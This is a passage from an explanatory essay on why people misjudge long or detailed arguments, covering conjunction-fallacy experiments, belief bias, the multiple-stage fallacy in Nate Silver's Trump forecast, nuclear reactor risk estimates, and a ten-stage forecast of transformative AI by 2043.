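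The bets show the direction of the error but not its size, because 0.48 and 0.50 are so close. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) measured the size in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. Twenty-nine students in Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, and so learned roughly what share of each box was solid-coloured and what share striped. They then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or particular kinds from two boxes, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. On average, their estimates were 3 percentage points too high for single boxes and 18 points too high for pairs. After a second round of watching, the students were better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones, but still overestimated the chances of pairs by 17 points.

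Most of the students seemed to average the two probabilities, giving extra weight to the lower one. If the lower one gets 80% of the weight, chances of 0.5 and 0.8 combine to 0.56, when the right answer is 0.40. An average can never fall below the lower of the two numbers, so people who average will never discount enough. In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave people memory aids for the separate probabilities, and the overestimation shrank. Ben would probably do better if he wrote down his four 80%s instead of holding them in his head.

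### Linda, the doctors and the forecasters

The best-known experiments use stories. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, a woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

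Tversky and Kahneman then tried, in what they call "increasingly desperate" ways, to make people see the point:

| Who answered | What they did | Share who favoured the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| 142 undergraduates | chose the more probable statement | 85% |
| 75 undergraduates | rated both, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the shorter one | 57% |
| 60 undergraduates | chose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
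| 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | rated both statements | 36% |

Training helped the last group, but it did not help 32 doctoral students in decision science who ranked eight statements about Linda, including the two critical ones. Of these students, 85% ranked the conjunction above the other critical statement.

Expertise didn't help either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors cases such as a woman with blood clots in her lung, and asked them to rank symptoms by how likely she was to have them. Breathlessness is typical in such patients, and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average across five cases, 91% of the doctors ranked a pair like "breathlessness and partial paralysis" as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers pointed out the error to another group of doctors, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their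 answers.

The experiment closest to arguments about the future took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Nobody saw both questions, so the first group can't have taken theirs to mean a suspension without an invasion.

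People don't overrate every conjunction, though. In another problem, a researcher picks a Mr F. at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the conjunction was instead that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, the error rate fell to 29%. When Tversky and Kahneman described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly. People make the mistake mostly when the added detail fits the rest of the story or what they already know about the person.

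### How far to discount a good story

People tend to be most persuaded by arguments whose parts fit together, so these results give a listener some reason to correct for a story's appeal. Tversky and Kahneman warn about lawyers who guess at a motive and political analysts who add plausible causes to a scenario. Each addition makes the account more coherent but less probable. In one of their experiments, students read about a meek businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might find. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did.

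Suppose Ana tells Ben that the council will approve her plans by September because the mayor wants the street finished before an election. Ben may find this more convincing than if she had given no reason. But if Ana is guessing what the mayor wants, Ben should think approval by September for that reason is less likely than approval by September for any reason.

In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends the same suspicion of predictions about technology, and invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds. This is consistent with his warning about the multiple-stage fallacy, because people can believe a story too readily when they hear it whole and still assign its steps probabilities that are too low when they have to estimate each one.

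It is much harder to say how large the correction should be. The Istanbul forecasters rated the detailed scenario more than three times as probable as the bare outcome, but that doesn't justify dividing every good story's probability by three. The two estimates can't both be right, but we can't tell from them which is wrong. The group that rated the scenario may have found the story too convincing, or the group that rated the bare outcome may have failed to think of Poland and so rated the suspension too low. Tversky and Kahneman themselves say that scenarios can help stimulate the imagination. Only experiments with known probabilities, like the ones with marbles, can establish that people give the conjunction itself too much credence.

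So Ben should apply the correction to the whole story and be more careful about applying it to the conclusion. Someone who hears a detailed account of how a war might start should doubt that it will start in exactly that way. But if they had never considered that route, they may still have good reason to think war more likely than before.

### Why an added detail persuades

Some critics think the participants understood the questions differently from the experimenters. "Linda is a bank teller" could suggest that she isn't a feminist, "probable" can mean "plausible", and "and" has several uses in ordinary speech. *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*, by the psychologist Katya Tentori, reviews the attempts to rule this out. Researchers have added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, had people bet real money, and reminded them that both events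 must happen for the bet to pay. Error rates fell, but most people still committed the fallacy. Asking how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, reduces the error much further in some versions. Marshall and Meins (2025), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that reasoning out loud reduced adults' errors when they were judging people, but not when the task involved objective probabilities.

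Tentori's own explanation is that people respond to how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. Evidence supports a claim, or *confirms* it, if it makes the claim more probable, even if the claim remains unlikely. To separate the two, Tentori and her colleagues described someone with a degree in violin performance and asked which was most probable: that the person is an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. The degree supports the music lessons much more than the umbrella, but more people own umbrellas. Among those who committed the fallacy, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. In a similar task about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers added that the person can ski and 21% that the person has a driving licence.

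On this account, people are applying a real skill to the wrong question. In another study, Tentori and her colleagues surveyed 200 students at University College London about things like driving licences, video games and cigars, to find the true frequencies among men and women. They then asked other students from the same university to judge 56 short arguments, such as one from "X is a male student" to "X likes cigars", in two sessions at least a week apart. The students judged how much the evidence supported the claim more accurately, and more consistently between sessions, than they judged how probable the claim was. So Ben might be right that the builder's diary is good evidence for Ana's plan, but badly wrong about how likely the plan is to work.

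The violinist task leaves another explanation open. Once people hear about the violin degree, music lessons are relevant to the conversation and an umbrella is not. People may be drawn to details that are both probable and relevant. If so, support as such would matter less. An experiment can test this by giving people a reason to care about umbrellas without making the person described any more likely to own one. There is also evidence that support can't be the whole explanation. *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (Schupbach, 2012) reports three experiments in which the conditions set out by an earlier version of the account seemed to encourage the fallacy, but people also committed it when those conditions were absent.

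Bovens and Hartmann's model of unreliable sources offers a more charitable explanation. A stranger who says something likely earns some trust, so it can be reasonable to believe a likely and an unlikely claim together from one stranger more than the unlikely claim alone from another. *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2011) tested two predictions of the model, that extra statements would change how often people commit the fallacy and that people would commit it more often when the statements come from reliable sources. Neither effect was found. A further experiment found that people can work out how reliable a source is from the likelihood of what it reports. People therefore have the ability that the model requires, but the model doesn't seem to explain their answers about Linda.

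Random slips don't seem to explain the fallacy either. If they did, the students in Basel whose estimates varied most from one attempt to the next should have made the most conjunction errors, but Nilsson and colleagues found practically no such connection. There may be no single explanation. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones, and concluded that people judge conjunctions by several strategies.

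### What a third claim costs

Almost all these experiments use conjunctions of two claims. An earlier experiment in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2009) comes closer to testing the effect of length. Sixty students at Cardiff University read about Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative and was good at mathematics. One group rated how far they would believe that Bill is an accountant and plays jazz for a hobby, which combines a likely claim with an unlikely one. A second group rated the same combination with another, more likely claim added, and a third rated it with another unlikely claim added, that Bill surfs.

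The extra unlikely claim lowered the average rating of the combination by about 23 points out of 100. The other extra claim lowered it by about 4 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet the students' average rating of that claim was not reliably above 50. If they had treated the claims as independent and multiplied their probabilities, adding it would have cut the rating of the combination nearly in half. The students more or less ignored this uncertain claim, although with only 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

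Jarvstad and Hahn also compared three rules for predicting which students would commit the fallacy. Plain averaging was right about 62% of them. A rule from the psychologist Robert Wyer, which takes the number halfway between the average and the product, was right about 57%, and Bovens and Hartmann's model about 50%. These differences could also be due to chance, but Wyer's rule came closest to the ratings themselves. The rules diverge a great deal for longer arguments:

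| Independent premises | Multiplying | Wyer's rule | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 20 at 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

Someone who averaged would not discount an argument for its length, and someone who followed Wyer's rule would still think that 20 such premises were slightly more likely than not to all be true. Nobody in these experiments judged 20 premises, so the lower rows are extrapolations. People may well become suspicious of a list that long for other reasons.

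### Listing the possibilities

People misjudge claims joined with "or" as well as conjunctions, which join claims with "and". With "or", the effect of adding detail depends on what the detail is about. In one experiment, people put the probability that an American death is due to natural causes at 58%. Other people judged the causes separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to all other natural causes. Those figures add up to 73%, although they cover the same deaths. About nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so in this case the separate estimates were closer to the truth.

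Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Spelling out what a claim covers, which they call *unpacking*, makes it seem more probable, while unpacking the alternatives makes it seem less probable. People might take an experimenter's list as a hint that the listed items are common. To rule that out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gave no such hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

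So Ben will probably become more confident that the kitchen will be ready if Ana lists five ways for the builder to make up lost time, and less confident if a sceptical cousin lists five ways for the work to go wrong. Either list may remind him of something real, but he should ask whether a list from the other side would have impressed him just as much.

Unpacking a category into its unusual members can instead lower people's estimates, perhaps because the examples make the whole category seem far-fetched. Even when there are only two possibilities, people's estimates don't reliably add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both below and above 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

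People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. A fault tree for a car that won't start might have one branch for the battery, one for the fuel and one for everything else. If someone removes the battery branch, "everything else" should become much more probable, because it now includes flat batteries. Participants were quite insensitive to such omissions. They also thought a branch mattered more when the researchers split it in two. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects.

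If listeners overlook unstated premises as they overlook missing branches, they will discount too little for them. An author who lists ten premises would then meet more doubt than one who states three and assumes the other seven. Most of the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues analysed needed at least one unstated premise.

### Valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions

The participants in the experiments described so far did not have to accept anything strange. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard studied how people judge arguments whose conclusions they find hard to believe. Their participants read short arguments and judged whether the conclusion followed logically, assuming the premises were true. For example, if no nutritional things are inexpensive, and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, then some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.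 This argument is valid, but few people believe its conclusion.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

Psychologists call this *belief bias*. People accepted valid arguments 33 percentage points less often when the conclusion was unbelievable, and invalid arguments 61 points less often. They were therefore far better at spotting bad reasoning when they didn't believe the conclusion, and they seem to have checked arguments properly only then.

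Rejecting the vitamin argument was a mistake in the experiment, because the question was only whether the conclusion followed. Outside the laboratory, the same person could reasonably argue as Moore did about his pencil and conclude that one of the premises must be false. But if they call the reasoning bad when they only mean that they don't believe the conclusion, they will look for a logical error that isn't there, and the speaker will keep defending the logic when the disagreement is about a premise.

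An unbelievable conclusion also differs from an unfamiliar premise. Most people have a firm opinion about vitamins but none about a cabinet-printing machine, so we can't use these figures to estimate the size of Ben's unfamiliarity discount for Ana's machine.

### Surprising claims and the people who make them

Listeners take the source of a strange claim into account. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) reports two experiments on how an argument's content and its source combine. In one set of materials, people read that an invented energy drink called FIZZ was good for them. Some read facts and figures, and others read anonymous personal opinions. The message came either from an independent consumer watchdog or from a circular e-mail with an untrustworthy-looking address.

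Trust in the source and the strength of the argument had effects that multiplied instead of adding up. Suppose a strong argument would raise Ben's confidence by 40 points if he fully trusted the speaker, and a weak one by 10. If he half trusts the speaker, the strong argument should move him by about 20 points and the weak one by about 5, so his doubt about the speaker takes about 20 points from the strong argument and only 5 from the weak one. Bayesian theory predicts this pattern, so on this point people reason roughly as they should. It also means that a distrusted speaker will gain little by improving their evidence, unless listeners can check it themselves.

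Collins and colleagues tested whether a claim also affects how reliable people think the speaker is. Participants rated someone's reliability from 0 to 10, read something that person had said, and rated the person again. One speaker was Michael, whom some participants knew as a clinical nurse specialist and others as a drug addict. His expected claim was that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is plenty to drink, and his unexpected claim was that one of the best remedies is valium.

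Among 131 people, recruited largely through a Swedish university, an unexpected claim lowered trust in the speaker by 1.1 points on average and an expected one raised it by about 0.5. Among 79 people recruited online, mostly in the United States, expected claims again raised trust by about 0.5, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2, too little to tell whether there was any effect. The online group may have lost less trust because they found the unexpected claims only slightly doubtful. When Collins and colleagues had other people rate those claims directly, the average was 3.0 out of 10 in the Swedish group and 4.3 in the online group.

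A larger experiment, with 416 people, did not ask about reliability. Participants read that Michael had made either the expected or the unexpected claim about coughs, and later that he said a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the second claim, and on average found second claims like this one 0.6 points less convincing if the first had been unexpected. So a surprising premise can make a speaker somewhat less credible on the next one, even when nobody asks about trust. The effect was modest, and participants judged one further claim rather than a long series.

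Collins and colleagues also found that hearing an unreliable speaker make a claim lowered people's belief in it, by 0.7 points among 99 people in the first sample and by 1.7 among 79 in the second. This fits Olsson and Angere's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. Not much in the scenarios justified this drop, though, since being a drug addict hardly makes Michael wrong more often than chance on medical questions.

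All this concerns people who take a speaker's word for something. Collins and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the speaker passes on evidence, as a laboratory does when it reports a test result to a doctor. The doctor isn't relying on the laboratory's opinion, but the laboratory could still have mixed up the samples. Most arguments involve both. For example, a photograph of the well would help Ben only if he believed Frank that it showed Ana's house.

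### Which way the errors run

The direction of the error depends on the task:

| Task | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Several draws that must all succeed | Estimates too high |
| Several draws of which one must succeed | Estimates too low |
| A story with a well-fitting detail | More belief in the story than in part of it |
| A broad claim, described without its parts | Lower estimates than for the parts added together |
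| A list with something missing | People barely notice |
| A valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion | Too many people say it doesn't follow |
| An invalid argument for a believable conclusion | Too many people say it follows |
| A surprising claim from a stranger | Less trust in the stranger, but not in every sample |

Unlike the other results, the last one isn't clearly an error. It is reasonable to lose some trust in a person who recommends valium for a cough, and Collins and colleagues had no record of the speakers' accuracy from which to judge how much trust people should have lost.

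None of these experiments varied the number of premises and their unfamiliarity separately. Jarvstad and Hahn's students judged two or three claims, and the third varied in likelihood, but the subjects were familiar, such as an accountant who surfs. Recent work has also kept to short combinations. *Coherence and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2025), for instance, concerns people who read about one event and then judge a pair of others. To measure the two discounts, an experimenter would need at least four groups, one for each combination of few or many premises and familiar or unfamiliar subjects. The premises would have to be equally probable in every group, by some standard other than the participants' own opinion, and the experimenter would have to know how often such conclusions turn out to be true.

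The evidence so far suggests that people don't lower their confidence enough when an argument is long, at least when they judge it as a whole and its parts fit together. It also suggests that they judge reasoning too harshly when they already disbelieve its conclusion. A long argument for a startling conclusion provokes both errors, which have opposite effects on belief, so we can't tell from these experiments whether its audience will end up believing it too much or too little.

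## Stage-by-stage estimates compared with what happened

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He used a *stage-by-stage estimate*, dividing the outcome into steps and multiplying the probabilities for each. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists his six stages: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of getting through each one, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

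By late March 2016, Trump had got through the first four stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that he would get through the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put the chance at about 75%. He won the nomination.

Trump's win is only moderate evidence against the original 2% estimate, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. Silver later wrote, in a passage reproduced in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. A 70% chance at each stage would have given 12%, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. The win favours the higher figure, because it was six times as likely if Trump's chance was 12% as if it was 2%.

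The March figures provide a separate check on part of the calculation. If the last two stages should have had a combined probability of 75%, the original estimate should have been about 5%, and the remaining increase to 12% has to come from higher probabilities for the first four stages. Silver was slow to make either correction. In December, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he added a note that the most difficult hurdles were still ahead. Morris (2016) reports in Fortune that Silver still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance in early January.

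Dividing the question into stages may not have caused the error. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argues that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver went beyond them. Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site, agrees with Silver's admission that he hadn't built a real statistical model. Someone who ignored the polls could have arrived at 2% in a single step, while using the polls to estimate all six probabilities might have produced a much higher number.

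### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky treats Silver's forecast as a clear example of a general mistake. He thinks three errors usually combine to make stage-by-stage estimates too low.

The most important mistake is failing to assume that the earlier stages went well. Silver needed the probability that Trump would collect enough delegates, given that he had already survived months of scrutiny and won early primaries. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured Trump as he was in August 2015, trying to collect delegates.

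People also treat a stage as necessary when it isn't, because they overlook alternative routes. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mistake mattered much to Silver's forecast. But according to Arbital, the sixth stage never took place, because Trump won so many delegates in the fifth that there was no fight at the party convention.

The remaining error is that people prefer middling probabilities, so the product shrinks as they list more stages. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

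Careful people may be especially prone to this last error. The markets' figure in March implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would get enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Without a market to cite, someone who had read about overconfidence might have been embarrassed to say 90%. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that people are usually overconfident, so he was worrying about the wrong problem. But both worries can be right, because a forecaster who gives a modest-sounding 50% at each of six stages ends up more than 98% sure that the outcome won't happen.

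### Imagined surprises and real ones

Even a forecaster who knows the chain rule can get the conditional probabilities wrong. Suppose that in August 2015 she thinks there is a 90% chance that Trump is a fad, in which case he has a 45% chance of passing each stage, and a 10% chance that he has a lasting hold on Republican voters, in which case he has a 95% chance of passing each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is (0.9 × 0.45) + (0.1 × 0.95), or 50%, as Silver said. But each stage he passes is evidence that he isn't a fad.

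| Stage | Chance of a lasting hold, if he has got this far | Chance that he passes this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The estimates in the right-hand column multiply to about 8%, five times Silver's figure. After the first four stages, the chance of passing the last two is 68%, close to the probability implied by the markets.

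A forecaster who lives through the primaries will probably make most of these revisions automatically. She sees the crowds and the polls, watches rivals drop out, and by March no longer thinks of him as a fad. In August she can only imagine him winning New Hampshire, and she can easily do that while still thinking of him as a fad who got lucky. Yudkowsky thinks people don't realise how much they would have to revise their view of the world after being surprised that often. He offers this as a guess, with a question mark, and cites no experiment.

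A reader who commented on his post suggested a reason. A surprising success normally has some explanation other than chance, but a forecaster can't search through all the possible explanations for every stage. When the success actually happens, she usually learns the explanation too. Before estimating the next stage, she can partly make up for this by asking how Trump would most likely have won New Hampshire. The answer can also lower her estimate, as it would if he could have won there only by spending all his money.

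### Kaufman's defence and the conversion funnel

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Kaufman had listed around 30 things that could go wrong between signing up and being revived. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman answered the charges one by one in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

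His probabilities were conditional, as he said in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed first. His main route was to have his brain scanned and simulated. He considered alternatives but found none that mattered, and he put physical revival below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He admitted that his first version gave middling numbers to various "other" categories, which added up to a 75% chance of failure, and he corrected this in a later version. He wanted cryonics to work and wasn't looking for extra stages, and before he did the sums he chose a probability above which he would sign up.

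Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprises and take each one fully into account, but he had tried. For instance, he thought simulating him was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. The commenter who wrote about explanations thought Kaufman could still have missed some connections between stages. Kaufman gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, which would make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival too. Nobody can yet check Kaufman's estimate against an outcome, so it can't serve as an example of the method failing.

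He also pointed to a case where the method works. Businesses often estimate a *conversion funnel*, the series of steps that turns a visitor into a customer. Suppose 100,000 people see an advertisement, 2% click on it, 10% of those put something in their basket, and half of those pay. The shop will get 100 orders. Kaufman says such estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate.

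The shop can count how many people with full baskets go on to pay, so its probabilities are already conditional on the earlier steps. It can also correct its figures every week. Silver had never seen a candidate like Trump reach the fifth stage, so he had to imagine what would happen there.

Another reply came from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. He recalled that the *superforecasters*, people selected for their unusually accurate records in such tournaments, used this technique all the time, and that he had never heard anyone call it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, without figures. Tournament questions are also usually settled within a few months or years, so forecasters find out when their conditional probabilities are too low. Still, his account counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

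Part of the disagreement is about the word "fallacy". Multiplying correct conditional probabilities is valid under the chain rule, however many stages there are. The three errors Yudkowsky describes are real, but, as another commenter complained, the name encourages people to dismiss any estimate with several stages without checking for those errors. Arbital more cautiously calls the fallacy "purported".

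### How engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident

American parties nominate a presidential candidate only once every four years, but nuclear engineers have a longer record to compare with their estimates. They have been multiplying probabilities since the 1950s, and by the end of 2012 the world's reactors had operated for more than 15,000 *reactor-years* (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

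The first attempts to estimate reactor risk stage by stage went badly. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a 1953 proposal from General Electric to examine every event in the chain leading to a disaster and combine the results. The company found within months that it couldn't get realistic figures, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one.

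Numbers like these are easy to arrive at. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, reports that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. The company reasoned that a reactor had three major subsystems and each would fail once in a hundred years.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was far more thorough. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a team of 60 people for three years. They used *event trees*, which start with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. They used fault trees, like the one for the car that won't start, to estimate how often a safety system would fail, tracing the failure back to pumps, valves and human mistakes.

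Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. That path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Other paths begin with a power cut or a stuck valve. Engineers multiply the probabilities along each path and then add up the paths, so the method allows for every alternative route they have identified. Rasmussen's team examined thousands of paths and estimated the total chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team acknowledged that it couldn't prove the list complete, but thought a missing path was unlikely to change the overall risk much.

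### Common-cause failure

Engineers protect reactors by installing spare equipment. If a pump fails one time in 100 when the operators need it, two pumps that fail independently will both fail only one time in 10,000. But several parts can fail for the same reason, such as when the same mechanic services both pumps wrongly. This is called a *common-cause failure*.

Even a small chance of a shared cause can matter more than everything else in the calculation. Suppose that each pump fails one time in 100, and that one failure in 20 comes from a mechanic's mistake that disables both pumps. That mistake will make both fail one time in 2,000, five times as often as they would if their failures were independent. With a third pump, three independent failures would happen only one time in a million. But if the same mechanic services that pump too, all three will still fail about one time in 2,000.

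The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion. In 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

As in the Trump example, the mathematical mistake is to leave out a shared cause, which makes the whole sequence seem less likely than it is. When the sequence leads to an accident, this makes people think they are safer than they are.

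### The estimates and the accident record

These figures show how often engineers expected accidents that damage or melt a reactor's core, and how often such accidents have happened:

| Source of the figure | One accident in about |
|---|---|
| Rasmussen's team, for American water-cooled reactors | 20,000 reactor-years |
| American plants' own assessments, mostly from 2008 or later | 10,000 to 250,000 reactor-years |
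| Makers of three newer designs | 1.4 million to 10 million reactor-years |
| World record to the end of 2012, as Raju counts it | 1,900 reactor-years |
| American record | 3,840 reactor-years |

Raju counts eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, including three at Fukushima. If the makers' figures had applied to all those reactors, even one accident would have been very surprising. He concludes that the record is almost impossible to reconcile with such figures, even if safety has improved rapidly. But the accidents happened in older reactors than the ones the makers were describing, so the comparison is indirect, and his conclusion depends on how much improvement one assumes.

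The American record is too short to refute Rasmussen's 1975 estimate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. It contains one accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in 3,840 reactor-years. If the estimate were right, there would still have been a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time. Worldwide, accidents have been about ten times as frequent as Rasmussen estimated, but that record includes Chernobyl, where the reactor had a very different design from the American water-cooled reactors his team studied.

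Even the number of accidents is open to argument. Raju would count six if he treated Fukushima as one event, while *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts between three and five core-damage events in the history of nuclear power. The same tsunami hit the three Fukushima reactors, so they aren't three independent tests of anyone's estimate.

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, set out the regulator's case against relying on the world record. Simple division treats all reactors as interchangeable, although they differ in design, location and regulation, and engineers have changed many of them after past accidents. They think an assessment of a particular plant is a better guide to its risk, but accept that engineers should re-examine their models if the assessments differ greatly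 from the record.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that assessments like these greatly underestimate the risk. It also reports the specialists' reply that many assessments cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant, so nobody should read them as estimates of the total risk. The method may therefore not be at fault, but a person living near a reactor wants to know the total risk, and an estimate that leaves out earthquakes understates it.

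The individual probabilities seem to have been fairly good. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates engineers assumed for components generally agree with operating experience, and that early estimates of how often initial failures would occur were too high. Errors are more likely to come from missing paths and from links between the steps. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that estimates are too low because they leave out the dependence between safety systems and the events they must respond to. An earthquake, for example, can both start an accident and wreck the equipment meant to stop it.

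The NRC acknowledged some of this in a later study of five plants, noting that engineers in 1975 had been less aware of shared failures and dependencies between systems. It also urged caution about any estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Ord and colleagues' point about particle colliders applies to estimates that low.

People can doubt a study's final number and still think well of its analysis. In 1978 a review panel praised the methods of Rasmussen's team but said that it had understated its uncertainty and hadn't dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The team hadn't predicted that operators would misread the situation and turn off pumps they needed, but it had warned that small leaks were more dangerous than people thought, and the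 accident involved one. Bartel quotes Robert Budnitz, a member of the panel, as saying about 40 years later that the team had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

### Ten stages to transformative AI

One of the boldest stage-by-stage estimates about AI came from Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who entered it in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, define transformative AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They divide its arrival into ten stages:

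| Stage, to be achieved by 2043 | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Much progress, not settled |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Not settled |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | No such system to price |
| They build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | Better robots, but not on that scale |
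| They hugely expand production of chips and power | 46% | Under way, not settled |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | No derailment so far |

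Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. They knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and made each probability conditional on the earlier stages. They also argued that a total above 10% would require probabilities that seem unreasonably high. The ten stages would have to average about 79%, while theirs average about 58%.

No stage's outcome is final yet, because the deadline for all of them is 2043. The last five are the easiest to follow, but we have learned little from them so far. If the risk of derailment is spread evenly over the 20 years, getting through the first three and a half years without one raises the overall probability only from 0.4% to about 0.5%.

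The technical stages matter more. AI systems can now do much longer and harder intellectual tasks than they could in 2023, so a forecaster today should probably put the first stage well above 60%. Yet even if she made it 100% and changed nothing else, the total would rise only to about 0.7%. She also has to ask whether a world with the right algorithms would be better at making AI learn quickly, run cheaply and control robots. If she decides that it would, and raises each of the other four technical stages to 80%, the total becomes about 15%. So the estimate depends far more on how the stages are connected than on any single stage, and Yudkowsky thinks people usually fail to imagine these connections.

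Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described the state of walking robots and self-driving cars in 2023, and both have improved since. But their robot stage requires cheap, capable robots in enormous numbers, and there are still few. People who expected better AI to speed up robotics and people who expected factories to be the bottleneck can both find support in what has happened so far.

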